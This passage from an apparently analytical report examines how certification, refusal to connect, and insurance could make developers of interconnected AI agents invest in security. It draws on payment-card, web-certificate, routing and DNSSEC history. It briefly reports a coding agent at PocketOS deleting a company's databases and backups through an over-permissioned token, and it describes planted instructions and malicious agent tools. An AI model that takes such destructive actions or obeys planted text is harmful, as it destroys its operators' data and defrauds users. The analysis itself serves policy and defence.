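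Standards also have to keep up with the technology. Trout and colleagues point out that detailed requirements need frequent revision, while a vague demand for "best practices" lasts longer but gives developers and auditors little guidance. Test results can also become outdated, since resisting last year's attacks may be little evidence that a system can resist this year's.

### Evidence from payment cards

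The main card networks introduced the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS, in 2004 for businesses that store, process or transmit card data. Banks and card networks require compliance by contract, and they can penalize businesses that don't comply and ultimately stop them from accepting cards. Large merchants usually need an outside assessment, while many smaller ones complete a questionnaire.

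Even with these penalties, many firms don't comply continuously. Verizon, which sold compliance assessments, reported that the share of organisations meeting every requirement at an interim assessment fell from 55.4% in 2016 to 27.9% in 2019. These figures show that an earlier certificate is weak evidence of what a firm is doing now. However, failing a single requirement is enough to lose full compliance, so the 72% that fell short in 2019 were not necessarily highly vulnerable to attack.

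Several certified companies suffered large breaches. Heartland Payment Systems passed an assessment in 2008, the same year intruders were copying data from its network, and the theft eventually involved about 130 million cards. Target was certified in September 2013, two months before attackers began stealing details of about 40 million cards. They got into Target's network with credentials taken from a refrigeration contractor, so customers could learn little from Target's own certificate about the contractor's security, which was what failed.

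A Visa executive said in 2009 that no breached company had been found compliant at the time of its breach. Verizon later made a similar statement about its own investigations. These statements can't establish that the standard works, because investigators look closely for a missed requirement after a breach and will probably find one in a large company. Companies that avoided a breach don't get the same scrutiny. A fair test would compare breach rates at companies that differed in compliance but had similar customers, data and exposure to attack.

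Agents make the problem of outdated certificates worse, because a developer can change the model, a tool or a permission the day after an audit. A certificate for Booker should state which version and permissions the auditor tested, and significant changes should trigger another test.

### Evidence from Cyber Essentials and trust seals

Cyber Essentials, which the UK government launched in 2014, requires much less than PCI DSS. It covers five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, user access, protection from malicious software and security updates. An organisation completes a questionnaire for the basic certificate, and an assessor tests its systems for the higher certificate, Cyber Essentials Plus.

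In 2015, a Lancaster University team led by Jose Such examined 200 known vulnerabilities and found that the scheme's controls fully or partly protected against nearly all of them. The team had selected common vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet, the kind the scheme is designed to stop. The result is good evidence for basic precautions, but it doesn't cover planted instructions, which can work on a fully updated system.

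The UK government also reports that organisations with the controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. Firms that volunteer for certification may already be more careful, and small firms that receive insurance through the scheme may be less attractive targets. These differences could explain the whole gap only if they made firms without the controls about 12 times as likely to claim. The controls therefore probably help, but we can't tell how much from the 92% figure. A 2024 government evaluation has a similar weakness. It relied largely on surveys, in which most certified organisations said they were confident in the controls.

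Evidence from firms that were required to get certified would be more useful, because careful firms could not simply select themselves into the group. The British wealth manager St James's Place required about 2,800 businesses in its network of advisers to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus, and reported 80% fewer security incidents. There was no comparison group, so some of the fall may have had other causes.

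Self-selection can also make a certificate misleading. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman used independent safety ratings to compare websites with and without a privacy seal from TRUSTe. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. Dishonest sites had the most to gain from looking respectable, and TRUSTe's checks were too weak to keep them out. Sites with a stricter seal, BBBOnline, were somewhat safer.

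A voluntary certificate is informative only if careless developers find it harder to get than careful ones do. But Anderson observed in 2001 that vendors paying for security evaluations would look for the most lenient evaluator. Compulsory certification removes self-selection, because everyone has to apply, but it gives even more firms a reason to seek out a lenient auditor. Random re-inspection by someone the developer doesn't choose would reduce that problem.

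### The rules for agents in December 2026

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) is binding, and fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. From 11 September 2026, manufacturers must report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, giving an early warning within 24 hours. They must also tell affected users. Most other duties, including secure default settings and security updates, begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers can assess most products themselves, though some important categories need stricter checks.

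The act covers software and devices that connect to other devices or networks. It also covers online processing that a product needs, if the manufacturer designed it or is responsible for it. The act would probably cover a phone app for Assistant and the developer's servers behind it. It probably wouldn't cover Booker if its developer offered it only as an independent online service. Manufacturers must check outside components they build into a product, but this duty doesn't extend to every agent the product exchanges messages with. Foundations that support open-source software have lighter duties and face no fines under the act, which may matter for the agent protocols.

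AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is voluntary but involves more outside checking. Trout and colleagues report that the company revises it quarterly and that certified agents must reach set scores in quarterly tests. The other three standards and frameworks they compare, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the international standard ISO 42001 and the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI, set no such benchmarks. Three of the paper's co-authors, including its lead author, work for the company, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.

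The paper shows how much the four differ by comparing how they treat invented answers. AIUC-1 prescribes technical safeguards and outside tests, while NIST's framework only recommends safeguards. STAR for AI has a general control for checking outputs, and ISO 42001 doesn't mention the problem. AIUC-1 has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying model or cloud service, so a certificate for Booker would not show that its model provider was secure.

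US government work on agents has so far produced guidance, not binding rules. NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The identity project that Booth and colleagues describe starts with agents inside a single enterprise and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, which are central to a network like Booker's. In October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed its guidance for single-agent and multi-agent systems as proposed. A November bulletin, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), left the division of responsibility among model developers, deployers and users to future work.

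The Agentic AI Foundation's protocols cover the link, but the Frontier Model Forum cautions that the security of MCP's access controls depends on how developers implement them. The Forum's June 2026 brief is a preliminary overview of good practice and includes no certificate or penalties. It lists identity management among the open problems. Forkast's *What is agent identity* (2026) reported that nobody had ratified a single standard for agent identity by mid-2026.

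An August 2026 report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, looks most directly at agents from different organisations. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems that one organisation controls, systems in which several organisations share agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. They argue that each developer has less control in the second group than in the first, and less still in the third. The booking network would belong to the second group if its three developers had agreed on common rules, but to the third if Assistant found Booker through an agent card without such an agreement. The report identifies who could act on each risk and where nobody currently can, but makes no policy recommendations.

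| Document | Binding? | Who checks? | Does it cover the link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, with most duties from December 2027 | Usually the manufacturer, with government oversight | Partly, through components and the product's own online services |
| AIUC-1 | Only if a contract requires it | Outside auditors and testers | Mainly covers the single agent |
| MCP and A2A | No | No routine outside check | Yes |
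| Booth and colleagues' identity project | No | Nobody | Mostly within one enterprise |
| Frontier Model Forum's brief | No | Nobody | Partly, through tools and shared permissions |
| Reid and colleagues' report | No | Nobody | Yes, as analysis |

Voluntary documents can still acquire legal weight. Trout and colleagues expect American courts to consult NIST's framework when deciding what counts as reasonable care, as they already do with its cybersecurity framework. A certificate alone would almost never settle a negligence case, because the court would still apply the Learned Hand test.

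Lawmakers can also turn a private standard into a requirement. Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation, published a standard in 1996 for devices that detect dangerous electrical arcs, and the US National Electrical Code required such devices in 1999. That three-year gap was short for household wiring, but the Model Context Protocol has existed for only two years.

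## Refusing to connect to insecure agents

Developers can enforce a security standard before any legislature adopts it. Payer's developer can reject requests from agents that don't meet it, and a platform can remove them from its directory. An excluded agent loses business, so its developer has a reason to improve security even if no court would make it pay for a breach.

### How a few developers can bring in the rest

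Suppose ten developers all connect to one another. As before, each unprotected developer has a 10% chance of a direct breach and a 20% chance of passing a breach to any given partner, and a breach costs its victim $4 million. A security package costs $200,000 a year. Its value to a developer depends on how many of the others lack it:

| Other developers without the package | Value of the package to one developer |
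|---|---|
| 0 | $400,000 |
| 1 | $320,000 |
| 2 | $256,000 |
| 3 | $204,800 |
| 4 | $163,840 |
| 9 | $53,687 |

A developer therefore buys the package only if at most three others are unprotected. If nobody has it, nobody buys it, and each developer's expected loss is about $3.5 million a year. But if six developers commit to it, each of the other four has at most three unprotected partners, so all four buy it too. Five commitments would not guarantee this, because the remaining five developers could each have four unprotected partners.

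Kunreuther and Heal call the smallest group that can tip all the others a minimum critical coalition. They prove that, under certain conditions, it is the cheapest group to subsidize. A developer that expects nobody else to buy the package needs a subsidy of about $146,000. Subsidizing six developers would cost about $880,000, compared with $1.46 million for all ten. If the six bought the package one at a time and each could see how many had already bought it, about $600,000 would be enough. The payments could then stop, because the package is worth $400,000 to a developer whose partners all have it. The six might not need any subsidy if they could sign a contract that took effect only once all of them had signed.

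According to *Supermodularity and Tipping* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2006), when developers differ, the best ones to persuade to invest in security are those that put others at most risk. In a three-airline example from Kunreuther and Heal, one airline is three times as likely as the others to pass on a bomb. Screening costs each of the other two 85. It is worth only 63 to them while the risky airline does not screen, but 90 once it does, so both then screen too. The risky airline won't screen first on its own, because screening costs it 200 and is initially worth only 162. Yet all three are better off once they all screen, and the other two could afford to pay the risky one to start.

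Tipping can't help, however, if the package costs more than $400,000 or if losses simply add up, as they do with separate frauds.

### What refusal adds

The six committed developers in this example stay connected to everyone. If they refused links to unprotected developers, they would no longer face contagion, and the package would be worth the full $400,000 to each of them, no matter how many others went without it.

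A developer could therefore act first without waiting for five others. It would come out ahead by buying the package and cutting off all nine partners, as long as it lost less than about $3.3 million a year in business. Cutting off every partner may still lose too much business for an agent that exists to work with others. But the loss shrinks as more developers buy protection, because there are fewer partners to refuse.

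Refusing to connect to insecure agents can also work in cases where tipping fails. Suppose the security package costs $600,000 and nine developers have bought it. The tenth would save $200,000 a year by not buying it, after allowing for its own risk of a breach. If the other nine refuse to connect to it until it buys the package, it will do so as long as its links to them are worth more than $200,000 a year. The same threat works when losses from separate breaches add up.

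Developers need to know which agents are unprotected so they can refuse them, but a certificate may be out of date. They also have to watch for indirect routes, since Payer could refuse to connect to an insecure travel agent and still receive its text through Booker.

### Web certificates and DigiNotar

When a browser opens a secure website, the site presents a certificate to prove its identity. The browser accepts the certificate if it comes from a company on the browser's list of trusted certificate authorities. Asghari, van Eeten and colleagues explain in *Security Economics in the HTTPS Value Chain* that any authority could vouch for any site, even one that had never been its customer. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, put the number of trusted authorities at about 600.

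This was close to the weakest-link case. A bank gained little protection by paying for a careful authority, because an attacker could still get a false certificate for the bank's site from a careless one. ENISA pointed out that websites therefore had little reason to reward authorities for good security.

In 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a small Dutch certificate authority. Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, traced their activity back to 17 June and counted 531 false certificates, including some for Google, Skype and the CIA. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July and cancelled the false certificates it found, but did not warn the public. In August, users at about 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99% of them in Iran, encountered a false Google certificate that could have let someone read their email. DigiNotar had passed yearly audits, yet Prins found a weak password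 and no antivirus software on the servers examined.

Because DigiNotar had no complete record of the false certificates, nobody could cancel them one by one. Browser makers instead removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and it soon went bankrupt. Larger authorities faced less risk of removal. Intruders had also obtained false certificates through Comodo in March 2011, but Comodo had about a quarter of the market, and ENISA wrote that authorities of this size were arguably too large to fail.

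Browser makers later found a way to remove large certificate authorities gradually. In 2017, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificates from Symantec, which had issued more than 30% of all valid certificates as of 2015. Chrome phased them out by October 2018, which gave websites time to replace them, and Symantec sold its certificate business. In 2024, Google said that Chrome would reject new certificates from Entrust after a series of compliance failures. Existing certificates kept working until they expired, so few websites were suddenly interrupted.

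Public logs of certificates made these decisions easier. Authorities had been able to hide their failures, according to a report summarised in CircleID's *A Look at the Security Collapse in the HTTPS Market* (2014). In 2015, Google used an early version of the logs to discover that a Symantec subsidiary had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Since 2018, Chrome has required authorities to record new certificates in logs that anyone can search.

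The logs help only if somebody reads them. Starting in February 2024, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 unauthorised certificates for an internet address run by Cloudflare, a large network company. The certificates appeared in public logs, but Cloudflare did not learn of them until September 2025. Chrome and Firefox did not trust Fina, but Microsoft did, so some Windows users were at risk.

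A similar log for agents could record each new version of an agent card and each change to the permissions the agent requests. Booker's partners could then see a change before accepting it, and other developers could check whether someone was impersonating them.

### Internet routing

The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks that announce to their neighbours which addresses they can reach. The protocol they use does not check these announcements, so one network can attract another's traffic by mistake or on purpose. The holder of a block of addresses can publish a signed record of which network may announce it. Other networks can then prevent many of these diversions by rejecting announcements that contradict the record.

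Each step is of little use without the other. *SoK* (2024), a review of the system's security, describes a circular problem: operators don't adopt the system because too few others have. In 2019, signed records covered only about 13% of address blocks under IPv4, the older and more common addressing system. *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory, 2024) reports that they covered more than half of IPv4 routes by May 2024. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right Past* (2026) reports a record high of 67.4% of all routes on 29 June 2026.

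A few organisations can raise these figures quickly. China's coverage rose from 4% to 81% in less than four months in 2026, after the national registry published records for the country's main internet providers, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*. Gouda, Fontugne and Testart (2025) estimated in *ru-RPKI-ready* that action by ten organisations could add 7 percentage points to worldwide coverage for IPv4 and 19 for the newer IPv6.

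Rejecting false announcements has spread more slowly. *Routing security in APAC* (2026), a post on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry, reports that only 26.6% of measurement points were on networks that rejected them in February 2026. The post explains that signing is low-risk, but operators worry that rejecting routes could block legitimate traffic.

Even so, that minority has a large effect because it includes the biggest networks. Madory found that all but one of the largest backbone providers were rejecting false routes by April 2024. *Keep Your Friends Close, but Your Routeservers Closer* (2023) found that refusal by these providers was the most effective way to stop false routes from spreading worldwide. Kentik reports that such routes now rarely reach more than a third of the internet.

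This is good evidence that a few well-placed gatekeepers can protect many others. The evidence of tipping is weak, since most smaller networks have not followed the large ones, perhaps because the large ones already protect them. A large platform that screens agents might similarly make small developers safer without making them more careful.

When only some agents refuse insecure connections, those that refuse can still be exposed through those that don't. On the internet, a network may reject a false route but send its traffic through a neighbour that accepts it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era*, simulated such attacks across the internet and estimated that 14.1% would succeed without the victim seeing the false route. Assistant would be exposed in the same way if it refused a fraudulent hotel agent but delegated the search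 to Booker, which accepted it.

The signed records also show only which network may announce an address, so an attacker can get past them by adding that network's number to a false announcement. Thieves did this in August 2022 to steal about $235,000 from users of a cryptocurrency service, according to Ipregistry. Networks reject announcements that contradict a signed record, but they still accept announcements for addresses that have no record, so a careless network that never signs can stay connected.

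### Discounts for secure domain names

Some registries rewarded security instead of refusing insecure customers. DNSSEC adds signatures to the records that translate domain names into internet addresses. In Sweden, a 2.5% discount on signed names had almost no effect. When the registry offered 5%, signed names rose from 4,000 to 172,000, according to CircleID's *Slowly Cracking the DNSSEC Code at ICANN 43* (2012).

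The Dutch and Swedish domain registries offered discounts for names signed with DNSSEC. By July 2017, domain operators had signed 52% of Dutch names and 51% of Swedish ones, but only 0.8% of .com names, which had no such discount (van Rijswijk-Deij, 2018, *DNSSEC Operational Practices*). The registries that offered discounts also promoted DNSSEC in other ways, so the discounts may not explain the whole difference.

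The Dutch registry paid €0.20 a year for each signed name and hoped that a few large companies would "entice the others", according to slides published by eco, a German internet industry association. The large companies signed, but few small ones followed, and a payment per name was worth little to a company with few names. In 2017, van Rijswijk-Deij found signatures on 63% of Dutch names run by large operators and 9% of those run by small ones.

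The discounts also encouraged only what the registries measured. Guidelines recommended replacing signing keys regularly, but the discounts did not require it. Large Dutch operators did not follow this advice for 92% of their signed names, compared with 61% for small operators. A marketplace that charged certified agents lower fees could have the same problem if it checked only that a developer had installed a control, not that the control still worked.

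But temporary rewards can have lasting effects. Norway's registry offered a 10% discount for about two years. *DNSSEC adoption heavily dependent on incentives and active promotion*, an article from the Dutch registry SIDN, quotes the Norwegian registry as saying that the share of signed names stayed at the same level afterwards. By contrast, effort in the laboratory game described earlier collapsed when a subsidy ended. Signing may have lasted because most of its cost came at the start, so developers might also keep a control that costs a lot to build but little to run.

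### Who could refuse insecure agents

Large business platforms already refuse connections in emergencies. Salesforce cut off Drift in August 2025, and in November it cancelled the tokens of apps from Gainsight, a customer-management company, after noticing suspicious activity. HubSpot and Zendesk, two other business platforms, soon suspended their connections to Gainsight. Salesforce also tightened its defaults so that most users could connect only apps that their company's administrator had installed.

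Model providers could have wider influence, because many developers depend on each of them. Anthropic and OpenAI review outside tools before listing them in their directories. But Claude users can connect to MCP servers that Anthropic has not reviewed, so a developer excluded from its directory is less visible but can still reach Claude users.

Protocol registries have so far done less. When the official MCP registry opened in September 2025, it checked that publishers controlled the names they registered, and its maintainers could remove malicious servers. It left code scanning to software marketplaces and other directories.

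Without screening, marketplaces for agent tools can spread malicious software. ClawHub offers add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. In February 2026, the security firm Koi Security examined 2,857 of these add-ons and found 341 malicious ones. OpenClaw then began scanning every add-on with VirusTotal, a malware-detection service owned by Google, and blocking downloads of any flagged as malicious. Its maintainers warned that a scan could miss a malicious instruction if it was well hidden.

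Checking a tool once is not enough, because a later version can be malicious. In September 2025, Koi Security reported that an MCP server for sending email had worked normally for 15 versions before the next one began secretly copying every message to the server's author. The author then deleted the server from the marketplace, but installed copies kept running. A platform that controls access tokens can stop a malicious tool immediately, while a marketplace may only be able to prevent new downloads.

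### When gatekeepers are dependent or careless

A gatekeeper that depends too heavily on a partner to cut it off may still be able to make a credible threat to refuse some of its requests. Suppose Booker's requests bring Payer's developer $1 million a year in income and $800,000 in expected losses from fraud. Booker's developer knows that Payer's developer won't refuse them all. But a threat to refuse only payments to hotels Payer had never paid before should be taken seriously, because Payer's developer might give up $150,000 of income and avoid $500,000 of losses.

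Having an alternative partner also helps. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Next Hop*, tested where internet traffic went when announcements contradicted the signed records. When no alternative route existed, traffic went only towards the unauthorised network in about a quarter of tests, compared with fewer than 10% when one did. Tian and colleagues suggest that, to preserve connections, networks may keep some routes that contradict the records, and many such routes result from honest mistakes rather than attacks. Similarly, a developer with two booking agents to choose from could more easily refuse an insecure one.

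Gatekeepers can also be careless, as DigiNotar's auditors and Microsoft's trust in Fina suggest. A marketplace that approves a dangerous tool bears only part of the loss it causes, so it may underinvest in screening for the same reason developers underinvest in security. Making marketplaces liable for approving tools without reasonable checks would give them more reason to screen, but it might also lead them to reject safe tools from unknown developers.

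Attackers can also exploit refusal to cut off legitimate agents. In January 2024, an attacker logged into the European address registry as the telecoms company Orange España, using the stolen password "ripeadmin". The attacker changed the company's signed records so that other networks rejected its genuine routes. Madory reports that the reach of one route fell below 20%. Someone who took over Booker's registry account could similarly make Booker's partners reject it. Registries therefore need strong login checks and a fast way to reverse mistakes.

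### Excluding rivals in the name of security

A platform may call a competitor insecure because it wants the competitor's customers. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI shopping agent was using Amazon customers' accounts. Amazon, which has its own shopping assistant, argued that the agent disguised itself as an ordinary browser and put customers' data at risk. Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying and of wanting to keep showing shoppers advertisements. Both companies could be right, since a platform can use a real security problem as an excuse to exclude a rival.

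American antitrust law usually lets a company choose its partners, although a monopolist has less freedom. Agreeing with other companies to refuse someone is riskier. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a gas industry association had used tests its rivals could influence to deny its burner a seal of approval, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for the burner. The Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed. Six booking developers that agreed to shut out a seventh could face a similar claim, even if they did it to improve security.

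European law can also require a dominant company to connect to others. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing another company's app could be unlawful if the owner had designed the platform for outside apps. But the court accepted that an owner could refuse a connection that would endanger the platform's security. A dominant payment platform that refused Booker would therefore need evidence of a specific danger, such as a failed test. Its case would be stronger if it had published the test in advance, required its own booking agent to pass and let Booker's developer apply again after fixing the problem.

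## Pricing the risk: insurance

An insurer can cover an insecure agent and charge its developer more, whereas a platform can only let the agent in or keep it out. Payer's developer could also require its partners to carry insurance. Business customers routinely demand this of suppliers, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

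Insurance moves a loss from one firm to another but doesn't in itself prevent the loss. A developer pays a premium every year, and the insurer pays if there is a breach. That is worth a lot to a developer that could not survive a sudden $4 million loss. Whether insurance also makes the network safer depends on how the insurer sets the premium and whose losses the policy covers.

### How the premium changes Booker's budget

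Suppose an insurer covers the full $4 million that a breach costs Booker's developer and charges the same premium regardless of the developer's precautions. The developer then has no financial reason to spend anything on security, a problem known as moral hazard, and the chance of a breach rises from 7.9% to 25%. The expected loss to Payer's developer and customers, who are not parties to the policy, rises from $474,000 to $1.5 million a year.

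If the insurer instead sets the premium equal to the expected claims, each precaution lowers the premium by as much as it lowers the expected loss. The developer goes back to spending $216,000. It has no reason to spend more, because the policy covers only the developer's own losses.

The figure reaches $400,000 only if the developer is liable for the other $6 million and the policy covers that liability. The premium then reflects the whole $10 million.

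| Policy for Booker's developer | Security spending | Chance of a breach | Premium that covers expected claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own losses, flat premium | $0 | 25% | $1,000,000 |
| Own losses, premium tracks precautions | $216,000 | 7.9% | $316,000 |
| Own losses and liability to others, premium tracks precautions | $400,000 | 5% | $500,000 |

Even though these premiums leave out the insurer's costs and profit, the flat policy would be hard to sell. It costs $1 million a year, while an uninsured developer would pay $532,000 for security and expected losses together. Only developers that expected to be unusually careless, or that greatly feared a large loss, would buy it. Attracting the careless developers is an example of adverse selection, in which a uniform price draws high-risk buyers and deters low-risk ones.

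Insurers usually respond by covering only part of the loss. If the policy paid half of Booker's $4 million at a flat premium, the developer would spend about $124,000 on security. That is better than spending nothing, but less than it would spend without insurance.

Liability insurance can also help with developers too poor to pay their victims, but probably only if it is compulsory. A developer with $5 million to lose has an expected cost of $607,000 if it goes uninsured. Full cover would raise this to $900,000, because the developer would then pay for losses it could otherwise escape through bankruptcy.

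### Theories of insurance in a network

*Competitive Cyber-Insurance and Internet Security* (Shetty, Schwartz and colleagues, 2010) studied insurers that compete for customers whose risk depends partly on everyone else's security. When insurers could not observe customers' precautions, there was usually no stable market. Where one existed, policies covered only a small part of the damage, and the network was less secure than without insurance.

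The network usually became less secure even when insurers could observe and enforce precautions perfectly. People who fear a large loss spend extra on security, and insurance reduces that fear. Customers were better off because they no longer carried the risk, but competing insurers had no reason to demand the extra security that would have helped each other's customers.

Lelarge and Bolot (2009) were more hopeful. As *Pricing and Investments in Internet Security* (2011) summarises their work, insurance encourages users to protect themselves if the insurer knows as much about their risk as they do. Such an insurer can charge careless customers more. Good information therefore seems necessary for insurance to improve security, but Shetty and colleagues' result suggests it isn't always enough.

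In the booking network, if Booker's developer raised its security spending from $216,000 to $400,000, it would be $68,000 a year worse off and everyone else would be $174,000 better off. An insurer that covered the whole network could offer Booker's developer a discount of $70,000 beyond the fall in its own expected claims, and still save $104,000. But if a competing insurer covered Payer's developer and the customers, it would receive the savings without paying for the discount. A single insurer for the whole network would solve this problem, though it could overcharge everyone.

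*Cyber-Insurance in Internet Security* (2012) models such a single insurer. It proposes giving well-connected users less cover, because they otherwise tend to rely on their neighbours' precautions. For Booker's developer, however, a higher deductible (the part of a loss that the customer pays) could restore spending to at most $216,000, its level without insurance.

*A Principal-Agent Mean-Field Game Model of Insurance with Risk Interdependence* (Cohen, He and Liu, 2026) adds an insurer that imperfectly inspects customers before a loss. A firm's expected loss depends on *e* + *xē*, where *e* is its own effort, *ē* is the average effort of the others and *x* measures how much the others affect the firm. The insurer chooses a base premium, a share β of losses to cover and a discount α for each unit of effort it finds on inspection. Firms can refuse the policy.

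Suppose the insurer pays half of the losses of Booker's developer. If it also takes 50 cents off the premium for each dollar the developer spends on security, the developer spends $216,000, the same as without insurance. A discount of 80 cents raises its spending to $400,000. The insurer could recover the discount by raising the base premium, but the developer would then buy the policy only if relief from the risk were worth at least $68,000 a year to it.

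Inspection errors make large discounts less attractive, since a careful firm may not get the discount it has earned. In Cohen and colleagues' model, this uncertainty costs the firm γα²σ²/2, where γ is its dislike of risk, α is the size of the discount and σ is the typical size of the error. This cost is 2.56 times as high for an 80-cent discount as for a 50-cent one. Better audits therefore let an insurer reward precautions more strongly. In Cohen and colleagues' simulations, offering two different policies raised the insurer's profit, but offering more than two added little.

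The model has limits as a guide to agents. Its insurer maximises profit rather than security. All firms affect one another equally, so no firm is a hub, and security depends on the sum of their efforts. The model is therefore of little use for analysing a chain of delegated permissions, in which one careless developer can expose the rest.

### What cyber insurance has achieved

Cyber insurance has existed since the late 1990s, so there is some evidence of how insurers behave. The market is still small. The insurer Munich Re estimated that it was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025 and would reach about $28 billion by 2030, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026).

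Most cyber losses are uninsured. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurance covers 28% of an insured business's losses in the average breach. They estimate that between 1% and 10% of all cyber losses are insured, but also cite total losses in the tens of trillions of dollars. These figures are inconsistent, because 1% of $10 trillion is $100 billion, far more than a market with $16 billion in premiums could pay. The total is probably far too high, which suggests that losses from cyberattacks have been poorly measured.

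In 2020 and 2021, insurers paid many claims for ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They responded by raising prices, and the broker Marsh reported that American cyber insurance cost 130% more in the last quarter of 2021 than a year earlier. Insurers also began to require more security, including multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Prices later fell as insurers competed for customers again.

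Trout and colleagues argue that insurers could have reduced the ransomware losses by demanding this control earlier. But when premiums are low, a strict insurer risks losing customers to a rival that asks fewer questions. Insurers were therefore in a similar position to the developers, in that all of them would have gained from higher standards but each had a reason not to go first.

A 2023 study by Marsh's parent company compared customers' answers to security questionnaires with their claims. Organisations that had hardened their systems, for instance by switching off unneeded services, were less than a fifth as likely to have an incident as those that had not. Multi-factor authentication did much less, and helped mainly when a firm used it for all remote and administrator access. Insurers can use the study's ranking of controls to set discounts, but the study doesn't show how much each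 control achieved by itself, because firms that take one precaution tend to take others too.

Trout and colleagues see further evidence in insurers' results. They find that the quarter of American cyber insurers with the lowest loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) consistently had ratios more than 20% below the market's. The gap between the best and worst quarters widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, which they attribute partly to better selection and advice. But ranking insurers by their results guarantees a gap, and with only 20 groups, a few large claims could have changed its size substantially. Higher prices or narrower cover would also lower the ratio without preventing any breaches. A German survey they cite found that losses at insured businesses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy, but the insured businesses may have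 been more careful to begin with.

In *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?* (2020), Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore doubted that insurers could regulate security effectively. They examined how insurers assess customers, prescribe controls and help after incidents, and identified market pressures that limit the effect of each. A 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff was harsher. As CSIS summarises it, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced their security requirements inconsistently, and may have financed the ransomware business by reimbursing ransoms. If they did finance it, insurance encouraged attackers as well as making some victims less careful.

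Discounts also have to be large enough to pay for the precaution. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers offer up to 25% off for excellent security. On Booker's $316,000 premium, the full discount would be $79,000, far less than the extra $184,000 of security that the network needs. If Booker were legally responsible for harm to others and the policy covered that liability, the premium at the lower level of security would be $791,000, and a 25% discount would be $198,000, enough to pay for the extra security.

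### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Parametrix, a firm that models outages and insures against them, estimated that America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of the loss.

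The remaining 80% to 90% was uninsured mainly because large companies had agreed to bear the first part of any loss themselves and had bought policies with low limits relative to what an outage could cost. Keeping part of the risk gives a company a reason to prepare for outages, such as by maintaining spare systems. But customers could not easily have caught CrowdStrike's faulty update, while CrowdStrike could have caught it by testing it better or sending it to a few computers first.

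Insuring customers gives a supplier like CrowdStrike little reason to invest in security. An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over the customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss, but it gets no more rights than the customer had. According to CSIS, for example, OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for intellectual property claims. If a fault in an OpenAI model caused Booker's $10 million loss, an insurer might recover only a year's fees.

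### Which policy pays when an agent causes a loss

Many companies don't know whether their insurance covers AI agents. Most of their policies never mention AI, and a policy that neither includes nor excludes a risk provides what insurers call silent cover. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was silent as of March 2026. Because the insurer hasn't charged for the risk, the premium gives the developer no reason to reduce it. The developer may also discover only in court that it isn't covered.

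Insurers have started to add exclusions for AI. In January 2026, the organisation that writes standard American policy forms introduced templates for excluding generative AI from general liability insurance. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have since filed to use AI exclusions, and that state regulators have approved over 80% of the requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a company could lose its cover because a plaintiff mentioned AI, even if AI played no part in the harm. However, an approved exclusion may never enter a policy. AIG obtained permission for one but said it had no current plans to use it.

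Insurers that specialise in cyber risk have been more willing to cover AI losses. Salangsang (2026), in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, writes that leading cyber insurers now state that a security failure caused by AI is still a security failure. But a company with $5 million of cyber cover might have only $500,000 of it available for an AI claim.

The wording of cyber policies causes trouble when no outsider breaks in. In April 2026, a coding agent at the software company PocketOS used a valid token with too many permissions to delete the company's databases and backups in nine seconds. Salangsang points out that such policies usually assume an intruder, and this incident didn't involve one.

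Reuters spoke to eight executives and several analysts about such cases in August 2026. Insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policies, and most were clarifying how existing terms applied to AI rather than excluding it. QBE said it would continue to cover conventional cyber incidents that AI had led to. But some insurers were discussing exclusions for a fault in one model that harms many customers at once, and some might not count it as a cyber loss when an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision (Claims Journal has the fuller version).

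A theft through Booker would fall between these cases. The criminal never logs in to anything, and Booker's request to Payer uses valid credentials. Whether a policy pays could depend on whether a planted instruction counts as unauthorised access under its terms. Booker's and Payer's developers should each ask their insurer about this exact sequence before signing.

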